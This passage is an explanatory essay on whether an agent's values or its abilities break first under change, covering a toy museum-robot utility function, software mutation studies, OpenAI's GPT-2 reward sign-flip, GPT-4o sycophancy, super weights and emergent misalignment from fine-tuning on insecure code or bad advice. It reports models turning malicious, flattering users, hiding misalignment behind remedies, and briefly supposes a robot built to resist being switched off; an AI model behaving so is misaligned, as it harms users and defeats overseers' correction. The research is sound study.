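The logic is sound, but there is little evidence that this process has shaped living things. Frank wrote in 2023 that compelling biological examples are hard to find, because biologists would have to trace the origin of a protective mechanism and then the decline of the parts it protects. His best example comes from engineering. Computer makers once paid a great deal for reliable hard drives. Later they spread data over arrays of disks, with enough duplication to survive the loss of one, and could then buy cheaper disks that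 failed more often. The example shows that the approach can save money, but engineers chose those disks deliberately, so it doesn't show how often evolution follows the same path.

### What would an organism's specification be?

To apply robustness in specification to living things, one has to say what an organism is meant to pursue.

One could treat the DNA sequence itself as the plan that each copy should preserve. For the two strains from Wilke and Adami, F is then the share of offspring that are still competent, and S is the share of those competent offspring that are unmutated. When half of all offspring carry a mutation, F is 0.55 for strain A and 0.60 for the more tolerant strain B. S is 0.50/0.55 = 91% for A and 0.50/0.60 = 83% for B, so B has the higher F and the lower S. FS is 0.50 for both strains because it is the share of all offspring that are unmutated.

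This trade-off follows from counting every surviving mutant as a failure. It resembles the one that the forum post claimed, but it does not apply to aims that a mutation can leave unchanged. It helps explain why tolerance is not always an advantage to a gene. *Mutational Selection* (2025) argues that new mutations compete with unmutated copies for limited places in the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. When a gene's function breaks easily, its mutants are at a disadvantage in this competition, so selection there favours fragility. The reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction favours tolerance instead, because genes must then work in many combinations.

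Still, few people would say that an animal's purpose is to preserve its DNA sequence. Reproductive success is a more natural candidate, and *The paradox of robustness* uses that standard when it calls many humans brittle for doing badly at inclusive fitness. People use contraception, adopt unrelated children and mostly ignore the chance to donate to a sperm bank, so if reproduction is the goal, they are competently pursuing the wrong one.

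An obvious reply is that evolution intended nothing. Natural selection is a process in which genes that led to more copies of themselves became more common. It has no plan to depart from, and most population geneticists doubt that it even reliably maximizes fitness. People never had the goal of maximizing fitness either. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and that the brain makes sex pleasurable whether or not it could lead to children.

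The other candidate is the set of drives people have, such as hunger, lust and affection for children. By that standard, a couple who use contraception have not lost their aim. Sex used to lead to children fairly often, and contraception broke that connection without changing the drive. The thermostat behind the closed door was in a similar position, but the household's wish for a warm living room could serve as the standard there, and evolution provides no such wish. If a specification has to be a stated or intended goal, S measured against inclusive fitness is undefined for humans, and it is a mistake to call them brittle in this sense.

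Despite the reply, the example also shows that a process that selects for one result can produce agents who want something else, and that the difference may stay hidden until their surroundings change. This would be true whether or not anyone had intended the result. It bears on whether an agent acquires a given aim, not on whether the agent keeps it.

### Is a decaying part like a drifting value?

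When a receptor gets worse behind a buffer, or an agent's values slowly change, a test of the whole system may find nothing wrong. The change may come to light only when the protection fails or the surroundings change. The edited RNA is perhaps the closest parallel to the agent's case, because the stored instructions drift while the product stays the same.

But Frank's receptor only becomes worse at distinguishing right molecules from wrong ones. Its function and the formula for fitness stay the same. An agent whose values have drifted may be as capable as ever but want something different, and Frank's model has no term for such a change. The model also predicts a shift towards parts that take fewer resources, whereas a value could drift in any direction that nothing corrects.

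The two can coincide when the part that decays is itself a drive. Animals on islands without predators are often much less wary than their mainland relatives. Wariness takes time away from feeding, so where nothing hunts the animals, selection can favour those with less of it. Their fear is a part that serves reproduction, and it has decayed like Frank's receptor. Because fear is also a drive, its decay has moved safety down the animals' list of aims. If people bring cats to the island, a bird there may go on feeding perfectly well while a cat walks up to it.

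## What survives when a line of a hand-coded agent changes?

The forum post's hand-coded agent has its goal written in plain text as a utility function, unlike the island bird, which evolved without a written goal. The post claimed that changing a single line would almost certainly break this agent, but that its values would never drift. A small agent of this kind fits on half a page, so we can easily change a line and work out what happens.

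### A museum robot in twelve lines

Suppose a museum has a robot that carries parcels from the loading bay to the office. The staff want their parcels quickly, but they care much more about the exhibits along the way. The robot's map divides each route into sections and lists how many minutes each section takes and how many exhibits the robot knocks over there on average.

```
 1  function predict(route):
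 2      minutes = 0, breakages = 0
 3      for i from 1 to length(route):
 4          minutes = minutes + route[i].minutes
 5          breakages = breakages + route[i].breakages
 6      return minutes, breakages
 7  function utility(minutes, breakages):
 8      return − minutes − 50 × breakages
 9  function choose(routes):
10      for each route in routes:
11          score[route] = utility(predict(route))
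12      return the route with the max score
```

Line 8 defines the robot's values and equates one broken exhibit with a 50-minute delay. Because the utility is a simple sum, using the average number of breakages gives the expected utility. The museum has four routes, each with two sections.

| Route | Minutes | Average breakages | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtyard | 3 + 3 | 0 + 0 | −6 |
| Gallery | 1 + 1 | 0 + 0.2 | −12 |
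| Glass store | 4 + 4 | 0.5 + 0.5 | −58 |
| Perimeter path | 35 + 35 | 0 + 0 | −70 |

The robot takes the courtyard route. The next table shows what it does after each of six edits, made one at a time to the original program.

| Edit | Route taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the loop in line 10 | None (the program stops with an error) | Broken |
| End the count in line 3 one section early | Gallery | Broken |
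| Swap lines 4 and 5 | Courtyard | Unchanged |
| Drop "− 50 × breakages" from line 8 | Gallery | Competent at another aim |
| Change the minus before "50" to a plus | Glass store | Competent at another aim |
| Change "max" to "min" in line 12 | Perimeter path | Competent at another aim |

The off-by-one error in line 3 is the hardest to classify. It sends the robot through the gallery, just as the dropped term does, so one delivery would not distinguish them. But suppose the curators move the gallery's exhibits from its second section to its first. The totals for every route stay the same. The robot with the dropped term still takes the gallery, because it ignores breakages wherever they happen. The robot with the off-by-one error now notices the exhibits and goes back to the courtyard. It has chosen differently between the same outcomes, so no fixed ranking of outcomes fits its behaviour,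 and it makes more sense to say that its predictor is broken than that it has a new aim. (Someone who counted any delivery as success would call it competent.)

Changing "max" to "min" reverses the robot's aim without changing the utility function on line 8. The robot now picks the route with the lowest utility, which is the same route it would pick if "max" had stayed and the whole formula had a minus sign in front of it. An inspector who read only line 8 would find the formula the museum approved and miss the change, because the robot's aim also depends on the line that uses the formula.

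The robot has this weakness because its planner and its values are separate parts. Sussman (2007), in *Building Robust Systems*, recommends such a separation, which he calls "generate and test", in which one part produces candidates and another accepts or rejects them. A living cell, for example, grows tiny struts in all directions and keeps those that meet a stabilizer in its membrane. Neither part depends on how the other works, so either can change without a matching change in the other. Sussman values this independence because it makes systems easier to adapt. It also means that a one-character edit to line 8 can send the robot to the glass store while its planner still works correctly.

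### Random edits to real programs

Three of the six edits changed the robot's aim and two broke it, but these proportions don't show how common each outcome is, because the edits were picked to illustrate the possibilities. Measuring how often a changed line breaks a program would require making changes at random.

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2018) mutated 22 programs containing more than 150,000 lines of code. Each mutation copied, deleted or swapped statements or machine-level instructions. They changed only code that the programs' tests ran, because changing unused code would do no harm. On average, 36.8% of the mutants still passed all their tests, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. Most mutations caused a failure, but it is too strong to say that changing a line will almost certainly break a program.

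Poor tests could explain part of this result, but not all of it. The average was 43.7% for everyday software, whose tests often missed more than half the code, and 26.7% for four small sorting programs whose tests covered every instruction. Schulte and colleagues also examined 35 neutral mutants of one sorting program by hand, and all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, ten changed internal variables in ways that didn't matter, and six did redundant work.

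Java programs seem to be less tolerant. Harrand, Allier and colleagues (2019), in *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants*, repeated the experiment on six widely used Java projects, and 23.9% of the mutants that compiled (could be translated into a runnable program) passed the tests. Only 98,225 of the 180,207 mutants compiled, and if the rest count as failures, as they do in the earlier study's definition, the share falls to 13%. Harrand and colleagues suggest that strict rules about which kinds of data can go where may leave a language less room for harmless changes. About 52% of added statements were neutral, compared with 22% of deletions and 15% of replacements.

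A program is more likely to still work after a momentary error than after a permanent edit. In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) ran ten short programs about 2.9 million times and changed one value once in each run, either by adding 1 to a whole number or by switching a true/false value. They chose programs whose output they could check completely, and it was correct in 68% of the runs. When they added 1, the share of correct runs ranged from 29% for a program that computes a digital fingerprint of a text to 94% for one that finds edges in pictures. Switching true and false did more damage, and about 47% of those runs ended correctly.

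Changing a single bit of a program can have the most drastic consequences, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra taught, but Danglot and colleagues found places where it never did. One of their programs sorts a list by picking an element, dividing the others into smaller and larger ones, and repeating the process on each group. The sort works whichever element it picks, so an error in picking one slows the program down at worst.

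These programs sort lists, compress files or serve web pages, and none was chosen as an example of a utility-maximizing agent. But the museum robot's planner is also ordinary code, and there is no obvious reason for it to be much more fragile than a sorting program.

### What passing the tests leaves out

In these experiments, "neutral" means that a mutant passes the tests, which is weaker than doing what the designers intended. One of the Java projects, Gson, converts data into text for storage. It has a method that turns a description of a data type into an equivalent one that can itself be stored. Harrand and colleagues produced a mutant that skipped this conversion and returned the description unchanged. The altered method ran about 6,000 times across 624 test cases, all of which passed because none covered the advanced feature that the mutation had removed.

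A mutation can also improve a program without affecting its test results, because tests don't check all the behaviour that matters. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, then generated 5,000 neutral mutants of each program, which passed the same tests as the original. Those tests did not reveal the bugs, but in eight of the programs at least one mutant repaired a bug.

The choice of tests determines which changes to the museum robot's aim go unnoticed. If the only test is whether the parcel arrives, five of the six mutants pass, including one that breaks an exhibit on an average trip. A time limit of ten minutes catches the robot on the perimeter path. To catch the others, someone has to count breakages, and one trial run may not be enough. If each trip through the gallery has a 20% chance of breaking something, the chance of ten trips without an accident is 0.8^10,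 or about 11%.

The researchers in these experiments classified only the mutants that passed, so we can only guess how many of the failed ones were competent at another aim. When Schulte and colleagues tested a sorting program only for whether it compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8% of the mutants passed, compared with roughly a quarter under the full tests. So more than half of the mutants ran to the end but produced the wrong output. Few of them can have been competent at anything, since a half-sorted list is of little use. A random edit can't easily redirect a sorting program's abilities to another goal, because the program has no separate line that ranks outcomes, as an agent with a utility function does.

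### If values are code, can they drift?

A reader of the forum post objected that a utility function is also code. If a random change can hit any line, it can hit line 8, and three of the six edits above changed what the robot pursued. So the claim that such an agent's values never drift is false if taken literally.

A weaker version of the claim might hold for a single edit, since the utility function is a small part of the code, but the risk grows as edits accumulate. Suppose an agent has 10,000 lines of code, 20 of which define its utility function. A random one-line edit has a 0.2% chance of hitting the utility function. After 500 such edits, the chance that at least one has hit it is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63%. This doesn't count edits elsewhere that reverse the aim, such as changing "max" to "min".

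Schulte and colleagues applied random mutations one after another to a sorting program of fewer than 200 lines, keeping only mutants that passed the tests. They ended up with 100 versions, each 250 neutral mutations away from the original. These versions still sorted because the tests checked sorting. If the museum's tests checked only that parcels arrived, the same procedure would preserve deliveries but could change the weight on breakages.

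A better defence is that "drift" was meant to cover changes that happen while the agent runs, not changes programmers make to it. The robot never rewrites line 8, so after a thousand deliveries, or in a different museum, it will still trade one exhibit against 50 minutes. The loan model described at the beginning learned from its applicants and came to treat them unfairly, whereas nothing the robot encounters can change its formula. Copying is also safer than it was for the installer who set each new thermostat by eye, because a computer can compare two files bit by bit and reject any copy that differs.

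The forum post was right to see this protection as an advantage of explicit values, but it covers only the formula, not the things the formula refers to. If the museum puts up a new sculpture and nobody adds it to the map, "breakages" will not include it, and the robot may drive into it even though line 8 hasn't changed. A fixed formula also keeps any mistakes it started with.

### A sign error at OpenAI

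In 2019, a mistake like the fifth edit happened in practice. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes experiments with GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million weights. People compared several continuations of a text and chose the best, and the training then rewarded the model for continuations of the kind they preferred. To keep the language natural, a penalty discouraged the model from straying too far from its original way of writing. The training tried to maximize

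total = reward − β × distance from the original model,

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

While reorganizing the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. OpenAI notes that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. OpenAI doesn't explain the arithmetic, but presumably reversing the whole total would have turned the penalty into a bonus for abandoning ordinary language, and the extra flip turned it back into a penalty. Raters had been instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write only that, and to do so fluently. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished.

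The mathematics shows why the fluency survived. If ρ(y) is the probability that the original model writes a text y, and r(y) is the reward for that text, the model that maximizes the total writes y with a probability proportional to

ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

If the original model was equally likely to write two continuations, with rewards of 1 and −1, and β is 0.5, then the trained model is e^4, or about 55, times as likely to write the better one as the worse one. Reversing the reward changes the exponent to −r(y)/β, which makes the worse one about 55 times as likely as the better one. The factor ρ(y), which carries the original model's command of English, does not change.

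The forum post *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* cites this incident in a discussion of AI outcomes worse than death. It describes an earlier assumption that the worst outcomes would require something extremely unlikely, whereas a flipped sign is a much more ordinary error. The incident shows that a small bug can make a working optimizer pursue what its designers rated worst. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, partly because a sign error that produced gibberish would probably have gone unreported. This error was also easy to spot, since anyone who had read a few samples during the run would have stopped it. OpenAI suggested giving the people who rated the texts a way to halt training, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line.

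A more recent error was in the balance between rewards rather than in a sign, and it was harder to see because many people liked the resulting behaviour. In lecture slides on this kind of training, Lambert describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it overpowered the main rewards. The new model did well on standard tests, and users in trials preferred it. Some expert testers said that it felt off, but there was no test for sycophancy to block the release.

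### When is a small error in written values costly?

These incidents raise the question of how exact a written goal has to be. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research proposal, notes that putting a minus sign in front of a description of values changes essentially one bit but leads to the worst outcome an optimizer can reach. By contrast, it notes that if the values form a smooth, bowl-shaped function, a slight change in its parameters moves the best outcome only slightly.

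Suppose a thermostat is meant to maximize the utility −(T − 20)², where T is the room temperature in °C, but the programmer types 20.5 instead of 20. The room settles half a degree too warm and loses 0.5² = 0.25 units of utility. Halving the error would cut the loss to a quarter. If the programmer instead leaves out the minus sign, and the room can be anywhere from 5 to 30 °C, the thermostat will choose 5 °C because it is furthest from 20. The loss is then 15² = 225 units, 900 times the loss from typing 20.5.

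The museum robot tolerates even large errors in the weight on breakages, because it has only four routes to choose from. The courtyard beats the gallery as long as 2 + 0.2 × weight is more than 6, so any weight above 20 gives the same behaviour, including 25 or 5,000 instead of the 50 the programmer typed.

Leaving something out of the formula an agent maximizes is usually worse than getting its weight slightly wrong, though how much worse depends on what is missing. For example, an agent might divide 100 units of money between heating (h) and food (f) for a household. In one version, the household's welfare is √h + √f, so plenty of one can partly make up for a lack of the other. In another, welfare is √(h × f), which is zero if either is missing. The best division in both versions is 50 each. The table shows how much welfare the household loses if the agent maximizes a faulty formula.

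| Error in the written formula | Loss if welfare is √h + √f | Loss if welfare is √(h × f) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of food 10% too low | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| Food left out | 29% | 100% |

The 10% error multiplies √f by 0.9 in the sum and lowers the exponent of f from 0.5 to 0.45 in the product. When food is missing from the formula, the agent spends all the money on heating because food adds nothing to its score, and in the product version the household starves.

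Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, made a general claim of this kind under the name "value is fragile". He argued that unless human morality, in detail, shapes the goals that steer the future, the future will contain almost nothing worth having. If a goal system captured everything people care about except variety, for example, its best possible world might be a single pleasant experience repeated forever. The argument depends on the product version of welfare being closer to the truth than the sum version, and on something pursuing the faulty goal hard enough to use up the resources everything else needs.

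Some critics point out that the usual examples are gaps in lists that people wrote by hand. A person who describes a face in words may forget to mention nostrils, but a system that has learned from thousands of photographs probably won't draw a face without them, and goals learned from examples might be similarly complete. Defenders reply that nobody knows how to check whether a learned idea of what is good matches the human one, or even how to measure the distance between the two. The notation of a program raised the same difficulty for "small" edits.

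Others question how strongly a system would optimize. An agent that was satisfied once the household reached a decent level of welfare, or that searched only among ordinary budgets, would have less reason to cut food to zero. People whose values differ somewhat often make similar everyday decisions, and their recommendations may differ only when each set of values is taken to its extreme. *Formalizing the fragility of values* takes a middle position, predicting that a substantial share of the approximate descriptions of human values that might end up in an AI system would lead to catastrophe under strong optimization and another substantial share would turn out well. It gives no figures for either share and proposes mathematical work to determine them.

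The seriousness of the error also depends heavily on whether people can correct it afterwards. The claim is most alarming if a system takes control quickly and keeps its initial values permanently. If its influence grows slowly, the outcome depends on whether people can find and fix mistakes faster than the system gains power. If the museum robot breaks a vase because someone dropped a term from line 8, the staff can switch it off and restore the term, unless it was built to stop them.

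## When a neural network is altered, do its abilities and its values fail together?

The museum robot's values were on line 8 and its planner was on other lines, so an edit could change one without changing the other. Training a neural network, by contrast, stores its abilities and behavioral tendencies in the same weights, so one might expect a change that damages either to damage both.

Whether a network's abilities and values fail together depends on the kind of change. Deleting part of a network removes whatever was there without pushing the rest towards any new behaviour, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the training examples more likely. So a network could withstand a lot of damage and still be easy to retrain.

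### Why a network can lose a layer

A network that spreads its work over many weights can lose one with little effect, as in the earlier Python example. It also tolerates small random errors in all of them, because the errors partly cancel. If a unit adds up 1,000 equal inputs and each is off by about 1% at random, the total is typically off by about 0.03%, compared with about 1% if the unit had a single input.

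The way the layers fit together also helps. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Current designs include direct connections ("residual" or "skip" connections) that carry a layer's input past it, so that the layer only adds a correction:

output = x + f(x),

where x is what the layer receives and f(x) is what it computes. If someone deletes the layer, f(x) disappears but x still reaches the next one.

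Suppose layer A adds 10% of its input and layer B adds 3. An input of 100 becomes 110 after A and 113 after B. Deleting A gives 103, and deleting B gives 110. Swapping the two gives 113.3, close to the original 113. Without direct connections, A would pass on 10 instead of 110, and B would never receive the original 100.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) studied eight language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with between 124 million and 6.9 billion weights. They deleted each layer in turn, or swapped it with its neighbour, and compared the model's next-word predictions with those of the intact model. The damaged models kept 72–95% of the original accuracy without retraining. Swapping did less harm than deleting, as in the example above, and models with more layers were more robust.

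The layers at either end were the exceptions. Without its first layer, a model spread its guesses thinly over many words. Lad and colleagues think the first layer is effectively part of the step that turns words into numbers, so deleting it gives the later layers input unlike anything in their training. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage to the Pythia models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept working.

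The idea that direct connections provide this tolerance came from image recognition. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a 2016 experiment in which networks withstood the deletion of layers only if they had such connections. The 2023 paper also reports that deleting any layer except the first from a language model had little effect.

Direct connections may not be the whole explanation. GPT-2 withstood deletions better than Pythia, perhaps because its training randomly switched off parts of the network (a method called dropout), which encourages other parts to compensate. The reason may instead be that GPT-2's layers are smaller, so deleting one removes less. Lad and colleagues did not separate these causes.

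Researchers found signs that different parts of a neural network do overlapping work, like the two routes by which cells break down glucose. When they tried to predict from the activity of units whether the next word fragment would be "-ing", no single unit did as well as a group of units. Earlier research they cite found that a model could lose about 70% of its attention heads, the parts that move information between words, with little effect on its performance.

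### A weight that some models cannot lose

A network that spreads its work across many weights can still depend heavily on one of them. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero, and the model began to write gibberish. Its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%. Most of these tests are multiple choice, so guessing earns a fair number of points. On the test that asks for the missing last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Removing 7,000 other weights, including some larger than the one they zeroed, lowered the average by less than one percentage point.

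The "super weight" is in an early layer and helps produce an unusually large signal, which the direct connections carry through all the later layers. The connections that protect a model against losing a layer therefore also make the whole stack depend on one number. Without the weight, the model favours filler words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top guess was "the", at 9%. When Yu and colleagues restored the signal but left the weight at zero, the model recovered about 42% of the lost quality, so the signal is only part of the explanation.

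Random damage to a single weight has about a one in seven billion chance of hitting this super weight. Deleting a random tenth of the weights would have a 10% chance of hitting it. In Phi-3-mini, where Yu and colleagues found six super weights, the chance of the same deletion hitting at least one would be 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. So F, the probability of staying competent, is close to one for a single random deletion and close to zero for a well-chosen one, as it was for the agents in the mazes.

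Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the super weights at published positions in five models, and all five collapsed. They measured this by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000. The model's score on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73% to 61%, so such a test can miss most of the damage.

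Subramanian and colleagues looked for super weights in five other models by size alone, and removing the weights they picked had no measurable effect. They conclude that the collapse is not universal. But Yu and colleagues had found that the super weight in Llama-7B was not its largest weight, so the search may have missed the weights that mattered.

Whole blocks of a network can be critical too. Some models split their layers into many "experts" and use only a few for each word. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small group of these experts is pivotal.

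These experiments scored next-word predictions and test answers, not values. They show that F is high for most deletions, but S, the probability that a competent system has kept its aim, remains unknown. Removing the super weight leaves the model competent at nothing, so S is undefined in that case. It's also unclear what S would mean for GPT-2 and Pythia, since their developers trained them to predict text and not to treat users in any particular way. To measure S, someone would have to remove layers from a model with safety training and check whether it still declined harmful requests as often as before.

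### Insecure code and unrelated malice

Most of the evidence about values comes from fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with code that contained security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

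Their controls suggest that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, and a model trained on secure code did not show the effect.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers picked the eight after seeing the results, because the model's behaviour on them was interesting, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

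Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences to complete, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, but described an armed revenge killing when it had been trained on insecure code.

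GPT-4o again became misaligned. The largest rise was 23 percentage points, on a test of deception. The effect was much less common among the open models. The table shows how many points lower each model scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, in two separate runs. An asterisk marks differences too uncertain to count.

| Model | Weights (billions) | First run | Second run |
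|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34* | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99* | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34* | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4–120 | None | None |

Only the first two models showed the effect in both runs, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that it appears consistently only in models with more than 200 billion weights. That threshold seems to be specific to insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Turner and colleagues, who used other training data, such as bad medical advice, and found that a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% for a model trained on medical data, 35% for one trained on financial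 data and 27% for one trained on sports data.

To compare good and bad advice, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect answers caused more misalignment than insecure code did, while correct answers caused none. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

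The control with the security course is less reliable than it first looked. Nadaf repeated it on a model with 14 billion weights, which gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on ordinary insecure code and 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. The educational version should have produced the lower rate, but insecure code has so little effect on models of this size that there may be nothing for the control to remove.

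### A character the model already had

Surprisingly, fine-tuning a model on bad code or bad car maintenance advice also affects its answers about politics. One explanation is that the model had already learned to imitate malicious characters before the fine-tuning. Playing such a character makes the model more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the character, which then appears in its answers on other subjects too.

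To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features. They looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning and turned them up or down. The most influential feature, which they called the "toxic persona", also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

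Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening one feature in an aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then looked for the text most closely connected with these features in a million web pages of the kind used in early training, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

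Nadaf found a related structure in a model not yet fine-tuned to misbehave. Nadaf gave the model the same reply twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. The differences for four unrelated topics overlapped about 650 times as much as expected by chance. Blocking the directions of these differences during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing.

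This is good evidence that the structure carries the misalignment, but blocking the structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. So it doesn't show that a network could learn to give bad medical advice and keep its other values.

Other results suggest that the fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's activity before fine-tuning how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* found that training a model on finance or sport also made it favour misaligned answers written by the medical model, in nine out of ten test pairs.

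Fine-tuning may wear away a model's safety training and reveal whatever was underneath, but this can't be the whole cause of misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this explanation, since models that started out better aligned fell further, though they note that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence against it. Training on bad advice made a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version. Before being trained on bad advice, the version without safety training had given harmful replies in a few narrow areas but was not broadly malicious.

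### How easily does the change reverse?

If fine-tuning mainly strengthens one character, a little more training might weaken it again. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used the same amount of correct health advice instead, the figure was 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. The health advice removed nearly all of the general misalignment, but the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

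*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that a misaligned model's misalignment fell to near zero when it learned from an aligned "teacher" model, even though the training texts were the same ones that had misaligned it.

Some quick recoveries may be partly illusory. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on the length of the replies in the training data. When the lengths were equalized, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *An Emergent Mirage* takes this as a sign that the whole phenomenon is more brittle than earlier work implied.

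Remedies for misalignment can also hide it instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies, including mixing in harmless data and retraining on good behaviour afterwards. All three could produce models that did well on standard questions but became as misaligned as before when a prompt resembled the original bad data. A value of S measured on ordinary questions would be too high for these models.

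Stopping training early may be better than repairing the damage later. Schreiber and Goldstein saved versions of each model during training and looked for the last one that was no less aligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. On average, these versions had already learned 93% of the task, which was writing insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level after 8 of 40 steps, and its alignment fell sharply only afterwards. But in two of the seven affected runs, a model stopped in time had learned less than 90% of the task. The result shows that a model can learn a skill and change its values at different times, but it doesn't show what happened to the model's other abilities.

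### Slipping back towards pre-training

Emergent misalignment usually starts with flawed training data. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a more general weakness. In pre-training, a language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of ordinary text. Developers then use far less data to teach it how to behave towards users. Ji and colleagues argue that further training after this tends to pull the model back towards its pre-training behaviour, as a spring returns to its resting length.

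In one experiment, researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training error than the reverse in every comparison, but the gap varied widely. For Llama2-7B, it was 0.159 against 0.202 in one case and 0.1719 against 0.1721 in another. This is weak evidence that returning to an earlier version is easier, because the two directions use different texts and the earlier version's answers may be more predictable.

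The other experiment is more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, and then on up to 2,000 examples of its opposite. They did this once with safe and unsafe replies and once with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour scored better at first, but their scores then fell faster and ended up lower. If the only difference had been their higher starting scores, they should have ended level with the others. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

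After the steep fall, the scores levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model approaching its pre-training behaviour. But the scores measured safety or positive tone, not how close the model was to its pre-trained self. A low safety score would also fit a model that had simply learned from the unsafe examples.

Their explanation treats a language model as a way of compressing text. The better a model predicts a word, the fewer bits it takes to store: a word with a probability of 1/2 needs one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 needs three. When new data disturb a model, its fit to each of its earlier datasets gets worse. Ji and colleagues derive that, up to a constant factor, the loss is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

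|D₁| × Δ₁ = |D₂| × Δ₂,

where |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pre-training and alignment datasets, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in how well the model fits them. This has the same form as the law for two springs joined end to end, in which the stiffer one stretches less. If the pre-training data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data changes 10,000 times as much.

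The derivation assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, and the most recent data may have more influence than their volume suggests. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still relies on this account to explain why alignment is fragile under fine-tuning.

If this account is right, abilities outlast values because abilities mostly come from the larger dataset. Nothing in the formula refers to values, and the results for film reviews were much like those for the safety data. A skill learned from a few thousand examples should therefore be as fragile as a value learned from the same number, and values that came from pre-training should be hard to dislodge. The account might also explain why 120 examples of secure code could undo the effect of 6,000 examples of insecure code. The insecure code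 was a small addition to OpenAI's own training, which had already made the model well behaved, so the model returned to that behavior.

### Measuring both under the same training

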